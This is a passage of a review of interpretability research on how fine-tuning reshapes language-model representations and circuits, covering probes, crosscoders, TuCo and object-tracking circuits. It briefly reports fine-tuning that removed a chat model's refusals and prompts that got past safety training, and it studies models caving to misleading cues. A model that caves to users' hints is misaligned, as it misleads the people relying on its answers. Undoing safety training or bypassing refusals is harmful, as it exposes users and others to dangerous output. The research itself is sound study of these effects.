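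Their runs at other learning rates give a rough check on the faster of Luo's two times. With the simple optimizer SGD, the drop came after about 3,000 steps at one rate and about 6,000 at half that rate, as steady movement predicts. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, the drop came after about 200 steps at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and about 1,000 at a tenth of that rate. The theory predicts a tenfold delay, but the delay was fivefold, so suppression slows at lower rates but not always in proportion.

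Some of the early drop is avoidable. Freezing the model's lower layers during the new task raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while accuracy on the new ones stayed above 99%. Keeping a fifth of the old questions in the training data raised accuracy on the old questions to 77%. The model evidently had room for both sets of answers, but ordinary fine-tuning did nothing to preserve the old ones.

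A similar reversal occurred in a real chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. After fine-tuning on ten examples had undone its refusals, fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals lowered the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 99.8% to 0.8%. This is weaker evidence of retention than the biographies, because a model with no safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning or unlearning, and Luo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for future work. It isn't obvious from their account whether kept abilities would fade faster or slower under RL. Rewards carry little information, which should make more of each update random, but RL also changes the weights less, which should slow drift. A long RL fine-tune at several learning rates, with probes for an ability that the rewarded task doesn't use, would show which effect is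 larger.

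## Comparing internal representations before and after tuning

Luo and colleagues could follow the slow decay of their models' representations because they knew every rule the models had learned. With full-sized models, researchers can instead run the same text through the base model and the tuned one and compare the activations. This comparison is meaningful because tuning starts from the base weights. Two models trained separately would generally encode the same fact along unrelated directions, so a probe trained on one would not work on the other. If a probe or a patch from the base model still works in the tuned model, tuning has kept the base model's encoding, which cannot be determined from test scores.

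### Facts and truth in Llama and Mistral

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the Instruct version that each company released and with a version tuned only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

They first used activation patching to find where each network holds a fact. A prompt gave four example statements marked TRUE or FALSE and then a statement to judge, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers patched in activations, one layer and one word position at a time, from a run on a true statement that differed only in its subject, "The city of Paris is in France". After each patch they recorded

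$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})},$$

which rises when the patch moves the model towards TRUE. Averaging $M$ over many pairs of statements gave a map of the layers and positions that matter.

The patches that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last word of the prompt. Across seven sets of statements about cities, the sizes of numbers, Spanish words and facts from the SFT data, the maps for the base and tuned Llama models had correlations of 0.979 to 0.998. For Mistral, the correlations were about 0.97 or higher, with one exception.

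These figures probably overstate the similarity. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to tenths. Since patches mattered at only three positions, most cells must be zero or close to it in both maps, so a few strong cells in the same places are almost enough to produce a high correlation. Individual cells still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the pattern also comes from the prompt, because any model judging the statement has to identify the city at its name and answer at the end. Comparing Llama's map with Mistral's would show how much of the 0.98 to expect from two unrelated models.

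The maps also show only where the information is, and tuning could have changed how the model encodes it there. To test this, Du and colleagues patched activations from each model into the other. Base activations almost always worked in the tuned model. For example, a Paris activation from the base model moved the tuned model's answer about Seattle towards TRUE. Tuned activations often failed in the base model. They conclude that the tuned models still use the old representations of facts but have also developed new ones, which the base model can't use. They present these results as heat maps and give no overall success rate, so it's hard to tell how much of the representation is new.

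The exception among the maps was the SFT version of Mistral on negated statements about Spanish words, where the correlation was −0.08. This model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements, so it would have answered TRUE after almost any patch, which makes the map uninformative. The researchers also dropped this model from their next experiment because it did no better than guessing there. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it means their evidence of retention comes from tuned models that could still do the task and leaves out the one from which we could have learned most about loss.

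In the next experiment they looked for a direction in the activations that stands for truth. They took the average activation over true statements and subtracted the average over false ones,

$$t = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}},$$

and used $t$ as a probe, estimating the probability that a statement with activation $h$ is true as $\sigma(h \cdot t)$. They computed $t$ from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table shows the accuracy for Llama, including what happens when the probe comes from the base model and the activations come from the tuned one.

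| Probe accuracy (%) | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's probe did better on the Instruct model than the Instruct model's own probe on three of the six datasets and slightly worse on the other three. Tuning evidently changed the direction for truth very little. On cities, the base model's probe was also far more accurate on the Instruct model than on the base model, so tuning can make information the base model already had easier to read.

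### Reading information and using it

Like the counting probes of Jain and colleagues, these probes show that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. A new probe trained on the tuned model can adapt to however that model now encodes the information, so its success shows that the information is present in some form, but not that the original encoding survived. A probe trained on the base model and left unchanged can't adapt, so the last column of the table gives stronger evidence than the middle one about whether the original encoding survived.

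To test whether the models use the truth direction, Du and colleagues added $t$ to the activations or subtracted it. They scored how far this moved the model from its original answer, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete certainty in the opposite answer. In the Instruct version of Llama, the model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88 on the six sets, and the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90. With the base direction added, the Instruct model judged "The city of Paris is in China" to be true with a probability of 0.94. Later layers must therefore still respond to the base model's direction. It remains uncertain whether the Instruct model relies on that direction in normal use, because researchers can push activations further than the model ever does by itself.

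These tests show only whether a model recognises a true statement, so they are little evidence of whether it can recall the fact unaided, or of its skills.

### Refusal and confidence

The same subtraction, applied to harmful and harmless requests, gave a different result. The refusal direction in Llama's base model had a very low cosine similarity to those in its tuned versions and generally had little effect in the tuned models. Du and colleagues found much the same in a small Qwen model and in Gemma 2 9B.

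Post-training strengthened refusal but did not create it. The base Llama model already refused 21% of the harmful requests in the test, compared with 98% for the Instruct model. But because the base model seldom refuses, it gives a poor estimate of a refusal direction. The average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their subject matter, which may explain some of the mismatch. It would still be unsurprising if the representation of refusal had changed more than that of truth, since developers train directly for refusal, while nothing in their data requires a new way to represent that Paris is in France.

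Tuned models also differ from base models in confidence, the probability they give to the words they choose. One possible explanation was *entropy neurons* in the last layer. These have large weights but hardly favour one word over another, so they make the whole distribution sharper or flatter without changing which word is most likely. For each model, the researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights, then selected the ten of those with the most even effect on the vocabulary. In five pairs of base and tuned models, eight to ten of these neurons were the same in both, with almost the same weights.

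Researchers who compared the weights of entropy neurons before and after tuning concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. Their evidence is incomplete because they didn't compare how strongly the neurons fire. Tuning could leave a neuron's weights unchanged and still change the model's confidence by altering earlier layers so that they activate the neuron more strongly.

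### An old signal that triggers a new behaviour

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try something else. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this behavior, called *backtracking*, in the 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had tuned on R1's reasoning. The model generated reasoning for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both the reasoning model and its base model on these texts, and computed the difference between the average activation shortly before backtracking and the average elsewhere in the text.

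This difference worked best when taken from layer 10, between 13 and 8 tokens before the model backtracked, which is usually where the previous sentence starts. The signal comes before the word "Wait", so it isn't just a trace of that word.

Adding the base model's version of the signal to the reasoning model's activations as it wrote made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding its own version did. Neither version made the base model backtrack. The two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. The base model therefore already had something close to this representation, and tuning taught the model to respond to it by backtracking.

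Several checks support this. Signals taken from other kinds of reasoning step, such as setting up the problem, had much less effect, and so did increasing the overall size of the activations. When the researchers passed the base version of the signal through the matrix that scores the next token, it didn't raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so it doesn't work simply by favouring those words. However, random noise also had a noticeable effect, which suggests that the reasoning model is easily pushed into backtracking.

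Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. The signal is present in its activations almost all the time and predicts backtracking poorly. The model sometimes backtracks when the signal is absent, and sometimes doesn't when it is strong. They suspect that the model combines several signals of this kind, and they offer the result as proof that such representations exist in base models, not as an account of how reasoning works. The direction affects the model's behavior but predicts it poorly, which is the reverse of the usual problem with probes.

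"Latent reasoning" may also overstate what the base model does, because the base model was reading text that the reasoning model had written. Tracking whether a writer is about to change their mind helps a model predict the next word in such a text. The base model may therefore have represented another writer's doubt without any tendency to check its own work. In that case, tuning would have connected an ability to notice doubt in a text with the act of starting again, which is a smaller change than teaching the model to reason but a larger one than teaching it a format.

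### Counting new features

Researchers can study a single direction only if they already suspect that it matters. To search more broadly, they can use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction, known as a *feature*, and researchers hope each one stands for a single recognisable concept. According to Du and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that an autoencoder trained on a base model could also reconstruct the tuned model's activations. This suggests that both models use largely the same concepts, but a dictionary built from the base model has no entries for anything the tuned model added.

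The *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds one dictionary for both models. For a text $x$ it approximates the two sets of activations as

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The number $f_j(x)$ measures how active feature $j$ is on this text, and it is the same in both sums. The feature's direction, $d_j$, can differ between the models, and $b$ is a constant. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to zero, the base model seems to lack the feature, and earlier researchers interpreted such features as introduced by tuning.

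Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested that assumption on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using activations from the middle of the network. The standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them were not.

Both causes lie in the way the crosscoder learns. To keep the number of active features small, training adds a penalty for each one,

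$$f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

If a concept contributes less to the base model's activations than to the chat model's, setting $d_j^{\text{base}}$ to zero can reduce the crosscoder's sparsity penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, though the base model still has it, and the base model's share ends up in the reconstruction error.

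The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two entries, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction. A shared entry with activity $f$ adds $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ to the training penalty. The two separate entries add the same amount, $f\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + f\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$, so training does not favour the accurate shared entry over the misleading pair. The researchers found 109 pairs in which a "base-only" and a "chat-only" feature pointed in almost the same direction.

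About 60% of those pairs were mostly active on different texts. In these pairs, the two models encode a concept in the same way but use it on different texts. This difference is a real effect of tuning, and counting new features would misrepresent it.

To identify the false cases, Minder and colleagues calculated what multiple of each chat-only feature best fits the base model's activations, and what multiple best fits the chat model's. The first multiple divided by the second is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a shared one. They also trained a second crosscoder that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once, keeping only the strongest. Splitting a concept into two entries then uses two of the available places instead of one, and training no longer rewards shrinking a direction to zero. The second crosscoder had far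 fewer chat-only features, and most of them passed the ratio test. They make up less than 5% of its dictionary, which has more than 70,000 entries.

Many of these features have a clear meaning. One responds when the user states something false, another to questions about the model's own experiences, and others to a requested length, missing information, or various kinds of requests the model should refuse. They concern how to behave towards a user, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, and none that the researchers describe represents a body of knowledge. About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's in a chat.

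The researchers then tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They took the base model's activations, added the contribution of chosen features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own using *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Near the start of a response, the half of the chat features that were most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Adding every feature in the dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start, but only 59% over whole responses.

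Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the base and chat models than the dictionary did. Much of what tuning changed is therefore outside the dictionary, and counting features leaves it out. Supplying the chat model's activations only at the turn markers worked about as well as supplying the best half of the chat features. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that base and tuned models disagree most in the first few words of an answer.

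The problem with the standard crosscoder also appeared in two Llama models and in models tuned with RL for reasoning and for medicine. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that tuning created from one that the base model already had but used in other contexts. The share of new features could be well below 5% of the dictionary, though the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct could contain new features that haven't been counted.

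They also noticed that the chat model's activations were larger overall. If the same is true of Llama and Mistral, the difference in scale could explain, without new representations of facts, why some of the patches failed when Du's group moved them from the tuned model to the base model.

### Bypassed abilities and the pretrained part of a response

Lee and colleagues (2024) examined whether models tuned with DPO to stop producing toxic text could still produce it. According to Du and colleagues' account of that work, tuning did not remove the vectors inside the network that promote toxic text. Instead, the model learned to bypass them through small shifts spread over the network. The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found have a similar effect, but they are confined to a few components.

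Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, offer a way to measure how much tuning contributes to a particular response. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running set of activations $x_l$. They write this step as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \underbrace{f^{\text{base}}_l(x_l)}_{\text{pretrained part}} + \underbrace{f^{\text{tuned}}_l(x_l) - f^{\text{base}}_l(x_l)}_{\text{fine-tuned part}}.$$

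The pretrained part is what the base model's layer would have added if it had received the same activations, and the fine-tuned part is the difference. They add up each part over all the layers at the last token, which gives two vectors $P$ and $F$, and define the tuning contribution as

$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert F\rVert}{\lVert P\rVert + \lVert F\rVert}.$$

If the two vectors have sizes 30 and 10, for example, TuCo is 0.25.

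The split into a pretrained part and a fine-tuned part is exact for every tuned model, because the base layer's output is added once and subtracted once. The split is therefore not evidence that the base model survives inside the tuned one. If tuning had damaged the layers so badly that no layer added anything, the formula would still contain the full pretrained part, cancelled by a fine-tuned part of the same size, and TuCo would be 0.5.

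Nuti and colleagues changed the balance between the pretrained and fine-tuned parts of models with up to 13 billion parameters, without further training. They did this by multiplying the fine-tuned part by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 as the model ran. When they chose the best factor for each subject in MMLU and tested it on held-out questions, accuracy rose significantly on 71% of the subjects, by an average of between 1.0% and 2.7% depending on the model. Enlarging the fine-tuned part by a quarter also made Llama 2 13B agree 24% more often with statements of Christian belief.

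TuCo depends on the kind of text. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web passage at least 89% of the time. The tuned layers therefore behave more like the base layers on text that resembles the pretraining data, as we would expect if tuning mostly affects how a model handles conversations. TuCo was also lower on prompts that got past a model's safety training.

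The measure can also detect changes that have no effect on the output. Nuti and colleagues prompted Llama 2 7B with more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. At first, as the number of examples grew, the final activations of the base and tuned models became more alike while TuCo rose, meaning that the tuned layers' computations differed more from those of the base layers.

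### Evidence of deeper change

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues showed, mainly with image classifiers, that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features. They gave the networks a new output layer with random weights, so the first updates adjusted the layers below to suit an untrained output layer. The features changed much more for inputs like the training data than for others, and the networks did worse on unfamiliar inputs than networks whose pretrained layers stayed frozen. This mechanism is less of a concern for language models, because developers normally keep the pretrained output layer when tuning them. But a model can still improve on its training task while its features become less useful elsewhere.

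A recent study of reasoning models reports a change in how activations develop over the course of a solution. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, had four base models and their reasoning counterparts solve problems step by step. They took the activations at the end of each sentence, compressed them into a short vector $z_t$, and assumed that at sentence $t$ the model is in one of a few hidden states $s_t$. Each state has its own rule for how the vector changes,

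$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, and the model switches between states with fixed probabilities. A fitting procedure estimates the states, the rules and the probabilities together.

The table gives averages over four sets of problems. "States in use" is the number of states, adjusted for how evenly the model uses them. The last column is 0 when the next state is equally likely to be any of them, and higher when the next state is more predictable.

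| Base model → reasoning model | States in use | Chance of staying in the same state | Order in switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Only the values in the last column rise clearly in most pairs. The chance of staying in a state hardly changed in the two smaller Qwen pairs, despite the paper's title emphasising persistence, and the number of states in use hardly changed in Llama. Harrasse and colleagues therefore describe a general reorganisation whose details vary from model to model.

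Their controls exclude some simple explanations. The differences remained on problems that both models had solved, so they don't come from one model answering more problems correctly. Shuffling the sentences of a solution largely destroyed the states, so the states depend on the order of the reasoning. In another experiment, they nudged a base model's activations towards the patterns of its reasoning counterpart, and the base model then did better on hard problems it had consistently failed. Its score on those problems could not fall, so a random nudge of the same size would be a useful control, particularly since random noise made Ward's model backtrack more.

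The main difficulty is that each model wrote its own solutions. A reasoning model's text moves through stages such as restating the problem, calculating, doubting and checking, while a base model's text is usually plainer. Activations depend on the text, so these stages would produce orderly states even if tuning had not changed how the network processes a given sentence. Ward and colleagues avoided this problem by having both models read the same text. Doing the same here would show how much of the reorganisation comes from changes in the network rather than differences in the text.

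Harrasse and colleagues suggest that RL rewards whole solutions and so favours models that stick with one strategy, which strengthens structure the base model already had. That explanation doesn't directly fit three of the four pairs, because DeepSeek trained those reasoning models by SFT on R1's text, without rewards. They limit their claims to mathematical and other step-by-step reasoning, and they didn't test whether tuning had weakened any of the base model's abilities.

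Narrow fine-tuning changes activations in more obvious ways. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each tuned for a single purpose, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or loving cats. They ran the original and tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web passages and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The average differences revealed the subject of the tuning even though the passages were unrelated to it. When the researchers added a scaled-up difference to the finance model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

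An agent built on GPT-5 used these results to infer what each model had been tuned for. With at most five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose of the tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

The researchers think that this is a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so a model can reduce its error by always favouring that subject. To test this, they ran the tuned model but reset its activations along this one direction to the base model's values. Its error on the tuning data rose. On ordinary web text, error fell in the Qwen and Llama models but not in Gemma, whose activations had moved so far that resetting almost any direction did harm. In Qwen and Llama, the constant bias towards the subject evidently interfered with predictions that the rest of the network could still make. This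 is a mild form of forgetting, in which an ability is impaired but not lost.

These traces seem specific to narrow tuning. Ordinary chat tuning left few or none, and tuning for a broader professional domain left weaker ones. Experiments on narrowly tuned models therefore call for caution, because the traces in those models may be much stronger than any in a commercial assistant. The 33 models included some from research on emergent misalignment.

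Mixing ordinary web text into the tuning data removed most of the trace. With 40,000 tuning documents, adding 4,000 web passages weakened it substantially, and adding 80,000 made it nearly undetectable in most tests. However, the models sometimes learned less of what the researchers wanted to teach. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with the smallest addition, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so part of the improvement may come from weaker learning.

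## Comparing circuits before and after tuning

To see whether tuning has changed which parts of the network do a particular job, researchers find the circuit that does it in the base model and test whether the tuned model still uses that circuit. Comparing activations doesn't show which parts do the job.

Most of these circuits consist of *attention heads*. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, which copy information from some earlier words to the current one. Each head selects those words in its own way. The layer's other main part, the feed-forward block, processes each word separately.

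### Seven boxes

Most later comparisons of circuits refer to *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which studied how a model keeps track of objects. A prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". The right continuation is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects would score 14%. The descriptions name each object before its box, so the model can't answer by finding the earlier "Box F" and copying what comes next.

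Llama-7B, an early base model from Meta, got 66% of these prompts right. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, versions of it tuned on computer-generated arithmetic, both got 82%, although the prompts are about boxes and involve no arithmetic. Goat was tuned with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning. Vicuna-7B, tuned on conversations that chatbot users had shared, got 67%.

To find the circuit in Llama-7B, the researchers used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that alters the signal along a single connection. They took the replacement signals from a noise prompt with different boxes, objects and question, and measured how far each replacement lowered the probability of the right object:

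$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}.$$

They worked backwards from the output. The heads with the largest direct effect on the answer looked straight at the right object from the last word of the prompt. Next came the heads with the largest effect on those heads, and so on, until they had four groups. In the order in which the model uses them, the groups are:

- *structure readers*, which gather information about a box's description at the point where its label first appears;
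- *position detectors*, which work out, at the label in the question, where in the list that box came;
- *position transmitters*, which carry this position to the last word;
- *value fetchers*, which use the position to find the object and copy it to the output.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff. The researchers took the top 90 and dropped those that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance. That left 72, of which 40 were value fetchers, 7 transmitters, 20 detectors and 5 structure readers. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average value, so that only the 72 could respond to the prompt, Llama-7B still scored 66%.

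Next they ran the same test on the tuned models, using the same 72 heads without any adjustment.

| Model | Further training | Whole model (%) | Llama's 72 heads alone (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66 | 66 | 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 | 97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 82 | 73 | 89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82 | 72 | 88 |

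Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% or less, so the tuned models clearly still rely on many of the heads that Llama used. But the last column overstates the match. If the old heads had stayed exactly as good as they were in Llama, and all the improvement had come from elsewhere, they would still recover 66 of Goat's 82 points, or 80%. The old heads account for 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained and 6 of FLoat's 16.

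A head could also belong to both circuits and do a different job in each. To test this, Prakash and colleagues patched groups of heads between prompts built to tell the possible jobs apart. In one prompt the book is in Box A, the cup in Box B and the computer in Box C, and the question is about Box C. In the other, the document is in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. Suppose we copy some heads' activations from the first prompt into the second. The model should answer "computer" if those heads carry the object, and "cross", the third object in the second prompt, if they carry the object's position.

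In Llama, 14 of the 20 detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters carried position, and all the value fetchers carried the object. The same heads did the same jobs in the three tuned models. This is better evidence of retention than the list of shared heads, because it concerns what the heads do. (The researchers never established what the structure readers do, and named them after the words they attend to.)

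### Where the improvement came from

To locate the gain, "Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" runs the same prompt through Goat and Llama and copies activations from Goat's heads into the corresponding heads of Llama, then repeats the experiment with FLoat. Copying the value fetchers' output raised Llama's score to that of the tuned model, and copying the position transmitters' output also raised it substantially. The paper concludes that the tuned models do the same thing as Llama but with better information about position, which helps the value fetchers find the right object.

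The result for the value fetchers is less informative than it looks because those heads write the answer. Copying their output into Llama comes close to copying Goat's answer, including any improvement made earlier in the network. The transmitters carry a position, not an object, so the gain from copying them is better evidence that tuning improved an intermediate step. The researchers don't say exactly where the better signals originate, but they suspect the signals come partly from the shared heads and partly from new ones.

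Goat's activations worked when copied into Llama, so the two models must encode positions and objects in much the same way. Du and colleagues often found the opposite with facts in later models, where activations from the tuned model failed when copied into the base model.

### From 72 heads to 175

When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search from scratch in Goat and FLoat, each model's circuit had 175 heads, more than twice as many as Llama's. Goat's circuit alone scored 81%, close to the full model's 82%. The paper's title, "Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms", describes only part of these findings. The old mechanism is still there and does the same job, but the tuned models' performance also depends on many heads that weren't in Llama's circuit.

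"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" describes Goat's larger circuit as approximately containing Llama's. By the paper's counts, Goat's circuit has 27 of Llama's 40 value fetchers, 6 of its 7 transmitters, 16 of its 20 detectors and all 5 structure readers, or 54 of 72 heads in total. This overlap is far above chance, which would produce two or three shared value fetchers, but a quarter of Llama's heads are missing from their original groups.

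Five of the 13 missing value fetchers only changed groups and are among Goat's transmitters. In FLoat, which had the same training data, four of those five are value fetchers again. This looks more like the result of an unreliable sorting method than of tuning changing what the heads do. The growth also depends partly on the researchers' choice to start the search with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in each of the arithmetic-tuned models.

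In a test reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers ran Goat's 175 heads alone in the untuned Llama. These heads scored 77%, compared with 66% for the complete model. Llama's own 72 heads also scored 66% in the same test, so the heads that Goat added were already useful before any arithmetic training. Some of Llama's other heads lowered the complete model's score. The researchers suggest that these heads push against the right answer, like heads that others have found in other models.

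Given the right heads, Llama scores 77%, against 81% for Goat. Most of the improvement was already available in the base model, much as Jain and colleagues would predict, and tuning mainly brought it out. This conclusion is limited to one task, which the base model already did fairly well, and the researchers acknowledge that they studied only three tuned models.

### Skills the base model lacks

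Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that this is an easy case, because a model that can already do a task has something for tuning to enhance. Developers more often tune a model because it does the task badly. The team therefore tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of maths problem that it mostly got wrong, such as adding, finding the lowest common multiple and continuing a number sequence. They also compared two other models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

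Patching connections one at a time takes too long in large models, so they used a method called EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of every connection at once. It needs a prompt and a corrupted version of it, for example with the plus sign changed to a minus. For each connection it takes the difference between the two activations and multiplies it by the gradient of the error $L$, averaged over five steps between them:

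$$\text{importance} \approx (e_{\text{corrupt}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\nabla_{e_k} L.$$

One study defined the circuit as the top 5% of connections and identified it again at each of ten checkpoints during tuning. The circuit's components hardly changed, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the circuit gained and lost connections mostly in the middle layers. The early layers changed little, and the changes became smaller as accuracy levelled off.

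In their view, tuning on a new skill rewires the circuit, whereas in Prakash's study tuning only added to it. Part of the difference may come from the measurements. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so components will look more stable than connections after almost any change, even a random one. The change rate also compares each checkpoint with the one before, so a connection near the cut-off counts as a change each time it drops out or comes back. Prakash's study compared lists of heads, not the connections between them, so both results can be true.

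Some evidence suggests that the changes in connections matter. When Wang and colleagues gave higher LoRA ranks to the layers whose connections had changed most, the tuned models did 2.46% better on average than models tuned with ordinary LoRA of about the same size.

Their study also shows that researchers can find a circuit for a task the model can't do. In most of the tasks, the circuit reproduced more than 80% of the base model's performance, even though the base model got most of the answers wrong. This measure, *faithfulness*, is how closely the circuit matches the whole model, whether or not the model's answers are right. A faithful circuit in a base model therefore isn't proof that the model already had an ability for tuning to build on.

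### A pretrained weakness that tuning switches on

Fine-tuning can preserve unwanted behaviour from pretraining. A chatbot that answers a question correctly will often change its answer if the user adds "I think the answer is B". Many people blame post-training, because human raters may prefer answers that agree with them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced the behaviour through the stages of post-training and found that most of the mechanism behind it existed before post-training began.

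One study used multiple-choice questions with four kinds of misleading cue: a suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example of the same question with the wrong label. It counted a switch from the right answer to the cued one as *caving*. It then looked for attention heads whose output, if reset to its value without the cue, restored the right answer. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the switches, pooled over the four kinds of cue. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

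Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights (two of the matrices that make up a head) for these heads into the tuned model. This should have removed cue-following if post-training had built it into those weights, but caving barely changed. So the difference in caving between the two models doesn't come from those weights. It could still come from the signals that the heads receive from other layers.

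Base models also cave often when they read the questions as plain text. Earlier comparisons missed this because they used the chat format, in which most base models get almost no answers right and so have few to abandon. When the base and tuned versions both read plain text, tuning significantly lowered caving in four of six models and raised it in one.

Tuning supplies the connection to the chat format. The researchers tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's replies, with no misleading cues in them. In chat format, it caved as much as, or more than, a version tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads they had found in Meta's chat model undid 54% to 73% of the switches. Without any training, adding eight harmless dialogue turns to the prompt raised the base model's caving from 22% to 69% on one set of questions. This is an example of what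 Jain and colleagues call amplifying an existing ability, though the ability here is a fault.

In 12 of 13 comparisons, the cue moved the model's probabilities further towards the wrong answer after a later stage of RL than before it. To find out how, the researchers took two models and ran the versions from before and after RL, each with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. In both directions, the swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level, so RL had evidently changed which tokens the middle layers attend to.

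One of the models failed one of the criteria set in advance for this test. Some random sets of layers moved the effect just as far, apparently because they included the layer with the most important downstream cue-following head. New random sets without that layer moved it by less than 30%. The circuit also plays only a modest part when the model writes its answer freely, so the result applies more to multiple-choice tests than to flattery in conversation. The tuning recipe also matters, since Meta's chat model was less easily swayed than another developer's model tuned from the same base.

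### Damaged circuits

If circuits survive when an ability survives, they should break down when it is lost. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared how the two main ways of tuning affect circuits in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then with RL, and looked for the heads behind its answers to chemistry questions in the original model and both tuned versions.

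They found the circuits by training a mask. For each head $h$, a number $m_h$ between 0 and 1 mixes the head's activation on the original question with its activation on an altered one, such as the same question with the options swapped:

$$\tilde a_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}.$$

Training optimizes the masks so that the model gives the altered question's answer with as few heads swapped as possible. The heads the trained masks swap are the circuit.

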